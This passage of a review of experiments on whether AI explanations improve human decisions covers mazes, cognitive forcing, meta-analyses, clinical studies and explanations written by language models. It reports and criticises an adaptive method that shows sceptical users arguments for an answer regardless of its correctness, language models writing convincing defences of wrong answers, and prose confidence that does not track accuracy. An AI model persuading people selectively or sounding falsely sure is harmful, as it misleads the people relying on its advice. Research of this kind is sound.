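This account gives faithfulness a smaller role than most research on explainable AI does. A valid route through a maze is good evidence for the AI's answer even if the AI found the exit in some other way. The full list of weights in a large linear model is completely faithful but of little use for checking a single answer. Fok and Weld limit the claim to isolated decisions, and accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do.

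Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. By their classification, the explanation allowed verification in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in three of the 24 results where the explanation did not allow verification, but in those three people did as well with only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the classification themselves when the results were already known, and there is some room for interpretation in what "enables verification".

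The theory is also too strict. In the invented clinic, the word "growing" raises the probability that a smooth lump is a tumour from 18% to 32%. That is enough to justify a biopsy, even though the doctor still can't verify that the lump is a tumour. An explanation can therefore improve a decision by moving the person's estimate in the right direction with little effort. Verification is the extreme case, in which the estimate moves to certainty.

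### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) proposed that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. On this view, overreliance is a choice, and an explanation will reduce overreliance only if it makes checking the answer noticeably less work. They tested this idea in five experiments with 731 online participants.

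Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route always went through a wall.

| Study | Participants | What varied | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 340 | Maze size (10×10, 25×25 or 50×50 squares); highlighted route or no explanation | The route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, with no clear effect in the others |
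| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | Highlighted route or written directions ("left, up, right...") | Less overreliance with the highlighted route, in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286, of whom 31 were new | How obvious the route made an error | No overreliance at all when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
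| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up to get an explanation | People gave up more for it in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted route than for written directions |

The comparison between highlighted and written routes is the most informative because both contain the same information, so an ideal reasoner would find them equally valuable. People who had to match a long list of directions to the maze overrelied more than people who could follow a line, and in an exploratory comparison they did no better than people with no explanation. The highlighted routes therefore helped by saving effort. The finding of no overreliance in study 3 is weaker evidence, since only 15 people saw the blue routes.

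Vasconcelos and colleagues use these results to explain why earlier experiments had found no benefit. In some, the task was so easy that an explanation saved little work, as may be true of judging whether a review is positive. In others, following the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, as when participants had to read a logical argument to check the answer to a difficult reasoning question. An explanation saves the most effort when the problem is hard and the explanation is easy to follow, and few experiments had combined the two.

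This is plausible but easy to apply after the fact, because whenever an explanation fails, someone can say that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard. Vasconcelos and colleagues first ran two experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the answer highlighted. They stopped early because the expected effects did not appear large, and later concluded that even their "hard" version, five paragraphs long, was too easy, since many participants had skimmed it for key words. Study 5 partly answers the objection because it measures how much people value an explanation separately from how they use it. A stronger test would be to measure the effort of a new task first and then predict whether explanations will help.

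Explanations also had an advantage in the mazes that they rarely have elsewhere, because anyone could recognise every error by a line through a wall. A credit model's list of feature weights contains no comparable sign when the model wrongly predicts default.

### Making people think before they accept advice

A designer can use cognitive forcing instead of making an explanation easier to check. Medicine already does this with checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 online participants. One group had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button.

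Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photograph of a meal and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and showed how much carbohydrate each suggested replacement would save and how similar it would taste. Other participants worked without AI or saw the suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with the AI's stated confidence.

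| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Ingredient and replacement both right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI had missed it, though they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Accuracy over all the questions hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the figures imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to about 67%, as people rejected some good advice.

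The experiment can't show whether the explanations contributed, because everyone who received AI advice also received an explanation. Forcing might have worked just as well with suggestions alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making people spend more time or effort even if they simply accept the advice. For example, a user who has to wait half a minute anyway saves less time by accepting it without thinking.

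Buçinca and colleagues also compared who benefited by *need for cognition*, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely right answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, the rise from 3% to 6% was too small to distinguish from chance. They concluded that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the difference in benefit is less clear than they suggest.

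Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also gave them slightly lower average ratings for trust and preference, though those differences could have been due to chance. Participants who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose between designs by asking users which they preferred could easily pick one that lets more errors through.

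### Adjusting explanations to the user's trust

A fixed design gives sceptical and credulous users the same explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested an assistant that adapted its explanations to the user's current trust in it. It gave reasons in favour of its answer when trust was low and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was high.

The participants were laypeople answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing synthetic patients from written symptoms. The experiments had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors per condition. Participants worked through 30 problems, answering each once alone and again after seeing a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

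Before any adjustment, doctors with high trust wrongly accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses, compared with 8% at lower levels of trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at higher levels. As with the dermatologists, doctors who trusted the AI more accepted more of its advice, both correct and incorrect. Adapting the explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. These are the best results from several comparisons, so they do not show what a typical user would gain. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried inserting pauses, which reduced overreliance but not underreliance. This may be because a pause gives people time to doubt an answer but no new reason to accept one.

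The method selects explanations based on the user's trust, not on whether the AI is right. If trust is low and the AI is wrong, the user sees an explanation supporting the wrong answer. The method can still help on average if sceptical users mostly err by rejecting good advice, but it does so by selecting which side of the argument they see. This is close to the selective persuasion that Atf and Lewis described.

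It also depends on knowing how much the user trusts the system. In the experiments, people reported their trust after every problem, just after learning whether the AI was right. A hospital doctor may not learn that for weeks. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from each person's past interactions instead, but none of their methods reliably identified when it was too low or too high.

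## What experiments show about explained AI advice

Most explanations are feature weights, highlighted words or examples of similar cases, which rarely expose an error as plainly as a maze route that goes through a wall. Researchers have pooled the results of experiments on these explanations. On average, people make clearly better decisions with explained AI advice than with no help, but barely better ones than with the same advice unexplained.

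### The standard experiment

Researchers choose a task with known answers, such as telling real hotel reviews from fake ones, and train or simulate an AI for it. One group of participants does the task alone. A second group also sees the AI's answers, and a third sees the answers with explanations. The researchers then compare how often each group is right. Invented results might look like this:

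| Who decides | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| AI alone | 75% |
| Person alone | 60% |
| Person with AI advice | 70% |
| Person with AI advice and an explanation | 71% |

A company could truthfully claim that its explained system raises accuracy by 11 percentage points, from 60% to 71%, but 10 of those points come from the advice and only one from the explanation. Only comparing the last two groups isolates the explanation's effect, because both see the same advice. Comparing the assisted groups with the first row, the AI alone, shows whether adding a person improves accuracy. Both groups do worse than the AI alone here, so there is no complementarity.

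Many experiments, including Buçinca and colleagues' test of cognitive forcing, lack a comparison group they need. Haag (2026) had to exclude 82 reports from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* because they had neither a group working alone nor a group given unexplained advice.

### Readable models and persuasive explanations

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of preregistered experiments, with 3,800 participants, on whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The model used either two facts or eight. Some participants could see the weights, while others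 saw only the predicted price.

People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output for a new apartment, so they did understand it. But they did not follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them. When the model badly misjudged an unusual apartment, they were worse at noticing and correcting the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload was the cause. The weights were the model's actual calculation, so an unfaithful explanation can't be the reason.

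Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which gives each a good chance of correcting the other. Participants judged whether beer reviews and Amazon reviews were positive, and answered questions from a law school admission test. AI advice produced some complementarity, meaning that people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone, but explanations did not increase it. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

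A study that measures only accuracy can easily miss this kind of effect. Suppose a person and an AI each answer 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Both are right on 65 questions, only the person is right on 15, only the AI is right on another 15, and both are wrong on the last five. Persuasive explanations then lead the person to accept the AI's answer in 10 of the 30 disagreements, regardless of who is right. On average she gains five correct answers and loses five, so her accuracy stays at 80%, although she now accepts a third of the wrong advice she used to reject. If the AI were more accurate than she is, the same persuasion would raise her accuracy without improving her judgement.

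### Explained advice against unexplained advice

To pool experiments with different tasks and scoring, researchers convert each result to a common scale. The usual one is *Hedges' g*:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, *s* is the standard deviation (how widely scores spread around the average), and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and explanations raise the average from 70% to 71%, *g* is about 0.1. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

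*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to pool experimental results. It found that explained AI support improved people's performance, but it found no effect from adding explanations to AI predictions. With only nine articles, the analysis could easily have missed a small benefit.

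Haag had 27 articles, which reported 33 studies. All of them tested feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples, and all used classification tasks in which each decision was simply right or wrong. Haag made both comparisons:

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained AI advice against no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Explained against unexplained AI advice | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

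If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, an effect of 0.52 means that a randomly chosen person with explained advice will outscore a randomly chosen person without advice about 64% of the time. An effect of 0.09 means that a person with explained advice will outscore one with unexplained advice about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The two averages come from partly different sets of studies, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the effect of advice alone. But they suggest that most of the improvement comes from the AI's answers.

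Even an overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, using a standard checklist that covers, for example, whether researchers assigned participants to groups at random and reported all their results. In the studies with a low risk of bias, explanations had an average effect of 0.05, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.14. In those with a high risk, it was 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45). We would expect this difference if weak methods had inflated the results, though only four studies had a high risk. Without those four, the overall effect is 0.07 and its interval just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15).

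Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the setting, but one check in the same analysis points to a simpler reading. About half of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. That share fell to 15% when Haag removed the five most unusual of the 68 results, while the average hardly changed, at 0.10. Removing the most extreme results is bound to make the rest look more alike, and real differences can be hard to detect in small studies. Still, most of these experiments are consistent with a small benefit in every setting, rather than a large benefit in some and a negative effect in others.

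The type of explanation made no reliable difference. The average effect was 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) for feature attributions, 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) for examples and −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) for counterfactuals. The last two intervals include both a small but useful benefit and a small harm. Haag suggests that the fit between explanation and task matters more than the type, since the same list of feature weights may suit one decision and distract from another. In an investment task that Haag cites, feature-weight explanations changed which information people paid attention to and sometimes led to worse decisions.

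Some limits of the analysis could hide a benefit of explanations. Haag counted AI advice that came with a confidence score as unexplained, though the score may already supply part of what an explanation would add. Haag also left out studies in which people saw explanations only after the task, as training for later cases. On the other hand, accuracy was the only outcome, so where the AI was more accurate than the participants, explanations could have produced the whole gain merely by making its advice more persuasive.

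### Explained advice against the better of person and AI

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. Their meta-analysis covers 106 experiments from 74 papers. Many experiments had several conditions or performance measures, so they yielded 370 effect sizes. Most of these come from decision-making tasks, and in over 95% of the combinations the person made the final decision.

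People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). For the average task in these experiments, leaving the decision to the better of the two would therefore have been more accurate.

Explanations made no significant difference to either result. The supplement to the preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), gives the averages:

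| | With explanations | Without explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of effect sizes | 142 | 228 |
| Person with AI, against person alone | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because many of the results in the two columns come from different experiments with different tasks, people and AI systems. Those differences could hide a real benefit. But the two analyses approach the question differently, and both found that any average benefit is small. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to the kind of task, the division of labour, and how good the person and the AI are to begin with.

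Whether people or the AI were better at the task made the largest difference. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each task. People classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

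If that is right, it weakens the usual reason for adding explanations. Developers often add them where the AI outperforms its users, to help those users decide when to overrule it, but these users are the least able to tell whether an explanation makes sense.

The research team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Only 171 of the effect sizes allowed the second comparison, because most researchers had not tested the AI on its own.

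This time, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation. They rightly call this result exploratory, since they tested many features of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways, such as having a stronger AI. The gains are measured against people working alone, so explanations could also produce them by persuading people to follow the AI's advice. AI agents did nearly all of the work, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage, which they regard as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

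### Learning whether the advice was right

A person can learn when to trust an adviser by finding out how its advice turned out. In most experiments on AI advice, participants answer a series of questions, see the AI's suggestions, and leave without learning which answers were correct.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis to see whether this mattered, in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They had released the analysis as a preprint in December 2025, titled *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025). By their count, only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with *outcome feedback*, in which participants learned the correct answers as they worked. (The preprint's table lists 11.) An earlier survey they cite found such feedback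 in only six of 124 studies.

Berger and colleagues used a meta-regression, which tests whether a feature of the experiments predicts the size of their effects. The table shows how much people using AI outperformed or underperformed whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. The figures for unexplained advice come from the preprint.

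| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All experiments | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Explained advice | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Unexplained advice | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

Among experiments that explained the AI's advice, those that also gave feedback did better by an estimated 0.60 (0 to 0.94). The data were about 21 times more probable if feedback made a difference than if it made none. There was no sign that feedback mattered when the advice came without an explanation.

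Explanations may work best with feedback because feedback helps people learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong advice. A radiologist who sees that an AI has highlighted the edge of a scan cannot tell whether that is a bad sign. If she then learns that the AI was wrong, and this happens several times, she can start to doubt its advice whenever it highlights the edge. Without feedback, the highlighting may only make the advice look better founded. If this account is right, the pooled results are disappointing partly because experimenters did not give people the feedback they needed to use the explanations.

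The evidence for this account is thin, however. Only 24 effect sizes combine feedback with explanations, and they come from at most five papers, according to the preprint's table. None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so experiments with and without it may also differ in their tasks, their participants or the quality of the AI. Berger and colleagues reran the analysis with each of the features that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, one at a time, and the direction of the effects did not change. This makes it less likely that another difference explains the result, but a combination of differences still could. The counts also need some care, because Berger and colleagues' figures add up to 172 effect sizes with explanations (24 with feedback and 148 without), whereas the preprint by Vaccaro and colleagues has 142.

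Berger and colleagues mainly compare the columns of the table, which shows whether feedback helps people who receive explanations. Determining whether explanations help people who receive feedback requires comparing the last two rows. With feedback, the estimates are 0.30 for explained advice and −0.02 for unexplained advice, but their intervals overlap for most of their length. Without feedback, the estimates are −0.31 and −0.14, and the intervals again overlap. These figures are compatible with explanations helping people who receive feedback and hurting those who don't, but they don't establish either effect.

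Bansal and colleagues' experiments also count against a simple version of the claim. Berger and colleagues list them among those that gave feedback, but explanations did not increase complementarity in them. The positive average for explained advice with feedback may partly reflect the choice of tasks, since Bansal and colleagues deliberately picked ones where people and the AI performed about equally well.

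Berger and colleagues argue that their results may understate the benefit of feedback, because most researchers reported only average performance over a whole session, including the early questions, before participants had learned anything. In three studies with data on each question, participants followed a better-performing AI more closely over time, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. Berger and colleagues' preprint concluded that explanations were useful "only when" people could learn from feedback, but they softened this in the published paper to say that explanations improve results "mainly when" people can.

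Researchers could easily test this claim by randomly assigning people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback, and measuring separately how much right and wrong advice each group accepted. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should help people reject wrong advice when they get feedback, and help less or even backfire when they don't.

Even a clear result would not apply to every workplace. Berger and colleagues note that people learn little from feedback that is noisy or late. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and she will never find out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

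### From online tasks to the clinic

The experiments in these meta-analyses differ from most real decisions. According to the preprint by Berger and colleagues, all 370 effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis come from laboratory or online settings, and none from routine practice. Of these, 332 come from experiments in which participants attended a single session. The median number of questions was 30. Only 141 effect sizes come from experiments known to have paid participants for good performance, and 164 come from experiments with crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay.

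These conditions could bias the results in either direction. Novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a bad explanation, and people with little at stake may not bother to read one. In the maze experiments, a larger bonus reduced overreliance. Explanations might therefore help more at work than in online experiments. But participants in a short experiment are paying attention to something new, and a clinician looking at her thousandth heat map may give it less thought.

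The usual design also limits what we can learn about reliance. In 236 of the 370 effect sizes, people saw the AI's advice while making up their minds, so they gave no independent first answer. Without one, researchers can measure accuracy but not whether the advice changed anyone's mind for better or worse, so they can't calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) or relative self-reliance (RSR).

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested AI explanations in an online experiment with 457 hospital clinicians from 13 US states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some descriptions came with predictions from a normal AI model, and others with predictions from a model that was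 deliberately given a systematic bias. The biased model might, for instance, wrongly diagnose pneumonia because the patient was 80 or older.

Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned the clinicians to see the predictions alone or with image explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased model, the highlighted areas had little to do with the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician might have noticed the problem. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

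| AI advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Normal model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Normal model with explanation | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model hurt clinicians' performance about four times as much as the normal model helped it. Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and even that may have been chance, since the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. A recovery of 7 points would be useful, so the experiment doesn't show that image explanations are useless. But clinicians who saw the explanations still did much worse with the biased model than with no AI, so a hospital could not rely on such explanations to protect patients from a biased model.

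The participants were clinicians judging the kind of case they treat at work, so this result is hard to attribute to inattention, as one might with online crowd workers. The students who recognized a bad classifier in the wolf and husky test had an easier task, because they knew some machine learning and only had to assess the classifier, while the clinicians also had to diagnose a patient.

Professionals err in both directions. Dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study relied too little on their AI, while the more trusting doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study relied too much on theirs, even though they learned the correct diagnosis after every case. Expertise and feedback can help people judge advice, but neither guarantees that they will judge it well.

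One clinical experiment suggests that people can use explanations to correct an AI. In a study by Lee and colleagues (2021), described in a preprint by Vaccaro and colleagues, physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of a patient and gave it feedback on particular features. The AI then used their feedback to produce a new assessment, which was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI alone and 75% for the therapists alone. The therapists could correct the part of the analysis they knew was wrong instead of having to accept or reject the whole answer. This is a single study, and Vaccaro and colleagues found only two other experiments that divided the work between people and AI in advance. In one of them, on writing summaries, people did better alone.

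Clinical research has so far focused on the same short-term outcomes as the online experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, found that most of them reported benefits from combining clinicians and AI. But researchers usually measured performance on a task, such as reading a scan, rather than what happened to patients afterwards. They often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested either.

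## Explanations written by language models

Most of the experiments described so far tested feature weights, similar cases or highlighted words. Large language models give their reasons in prose, and chatbots usually do so even when nobody asks. These reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but readers often assume that they do. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Faithfulness matters mainly to auditors. Someone deciding whether to accept an answer has more need to know whether explanations read differently when the answer is wrong.

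### Reasons for any answer, in any tone

A language model can write reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In mid-2024, Kim and colleagues took 12 factual questions with two possible answers each and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a paragraph every time, and nine of the 12 paragraphs defending a wrong answer contained no contradiction. A route highlighted as the solution to a maze is much more constrained, because it has to cross a wall to reach the wrong exit.

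The tone is just as easy to change. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) instructed models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the same answer. One question was what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. The correct answer, which the older model GPT-3.5 had chosen, is their velocity. When told to sound sure, it wrote that the carts would have the same final velocity, but when told to sound unsure, it wrote that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. A confident tone is therefore useful evidence only if the model is right more often when it sounds confident.

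### What models know and what readers think they know

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can calculate the probability it gives its own answer. Steyvers and colleagues call this the model's confidence. Chatbots do not normally display it, so readers have to judge from the prose whether an answer is likely to be right. In a first experiment, 122 people read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 (a Google model) and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

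Steyvers and colleagues used two measures to compare the readers' confidence with the models'. For the *expected calibration error*, they sorted the answers into groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is one group of answers, *N* is the total number of answers, conf(Bₘ) is the average confidence in the group, and acc(Bₘ) is the share of its answers that were right. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of 60 answers and 60% sure of another 40, and half the answers in each group are right. The gaps are 40 and 10 points, and the weighted average is 28. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, the readers' error was about 29 points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

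The other measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o, trivia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers' confidence | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, and very little of it reached the readers.

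The calibration figure probably overstates the problem in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Readers who expected a better record would have looked overconfident for that reason alone. This objection applies less to the AUC, which depends on how readers ranked the answers rather than on how high their estimates were.

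In a second experiment with 179 people, longer explanations also raised readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC at this task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes of overconfident prose, though they tested neither. First, developers train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Second, a model that has already selected an answer may continue with whatever text best fits that answer.

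### Testing persuasive explanations

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more persuasive prose changes people's decisions. Each of the 320 online participants judged 20 cases from one of two datasets. They predicted either whether a person's income was above a threshold, using facts such as age and education, or whether a secondary school student would pass a course.

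All participants saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 72% to 76% of the time on income and 67% to 69% on students. A quarter saw only the prediction. The rest also saw an explanation, which GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to discourage skimming.

Marusich and colleagues preregistered three predictions, recording in advance that they expected more persuasive text to lower accuracy, increase reliance, and weaken the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. They then explored the data for patterns they had not preregistered.

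| Measure | Status | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Preregistered | No significant difference between the four groups (p = 0.44) |
| How often people followed the AI | Preregistered | Higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03); a similar but uncertain rise with persuasive ones; no further rise with extreme ones |
| Link between confidence and accuracy | Preregistered | No evidence that explanations changed it |
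| Reliance on right and wrong predictions | Exploratory | Explanations increased both, and wrong predictions accounted for much of the rise |
| Time taken to decide | Exploratory | Longest with extremely persuasive explanations |
| Share of people who did better than the AI | Exploratory | 30% with the prediction alone, 31% with neutral, 22.5% with persuasive and 24% with extreme explanations; the differences could be chance |

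The experiment is good evidence that these explanations did not greatly improve accuracy, and moderate evidence that they made people follow the AI more. It gives little support to the idea that persuasive wording is what increases reliance, since neutral explanations had the clearest effect. The extreme versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. The finding that explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones is plausible, but it needs to be tested in an experiment designed for that purpose.

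Participants learned after every decision whether it was correct. Berger and colleagues had suggested that explanations help mainly when people get such feedback, but here feedback was not enough to make the explanations help, at least over 20 cases. Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with newer models and found the text similar enough that they would not expect very different results, but they have not tested those explanations on people.

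### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, seem to contradict this experiment, as they report that explanations did improve appropriate reliance. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict based on photographs and technical specifications, and the researchers selected the cars so that it was right on exactly 75% of them. Some participants also saw its verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Half of each group received written explanations of every verdict they saw.

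| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| All three verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues found that explanations raised the share of correct decisions, which they call appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw one verdict and by 3.8 points for people who saw three. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so they found no sign that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

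Both findings can be true because the AI was usually right, so people became more accurate just by following it more often. Across both pairs of groups, explanations raised how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, and how often they followed wrong advice from 60.0% to 62.3%. Since three quarters of the advice was correct, accuracy should rise by 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 3 points, which matches the observed increase. Accuracy would have risen by more than 2 points even if people had followed both correct and wrong advice 4.7 points more often.

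Explanations may still have improved people's judgement by an amount too small for this experiment to detect. People followed right advice significantly more often, but the rise in following wrong advice was not significant, and only a quarter of the 3,840 decisions involved wrong advice. The overall gain is also fairly uncertain. It passes the one-sided test that Mishra and colleagues preregistered, but its 95% confidence interval just reaches zero. In any case, all four groups would have done better by accepting every verdict.

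*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much clearer benefit on questions from the law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and found the right answer in 27.5% of the cases where it was wrong. With explanations written by a language model, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, though people still missed the right answer in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

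One possible reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to check the answer, so a written argument can save the reader work, whereas an explanation of a used car's price can't supply the missing facts about the car. But this can't be the full reason, because Bansal and colleagues used the same kind of question in 2021 and found that explanations made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

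### Sources that readers can check

Kim and colleagues followed their think-aloud study with a preregistered experiment on 308 people. Each participant answered eight difficult questions with the help of a fictional language model called Theta, which was wrong on half of them. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

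| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed a right answer | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Followed a wrong answer | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

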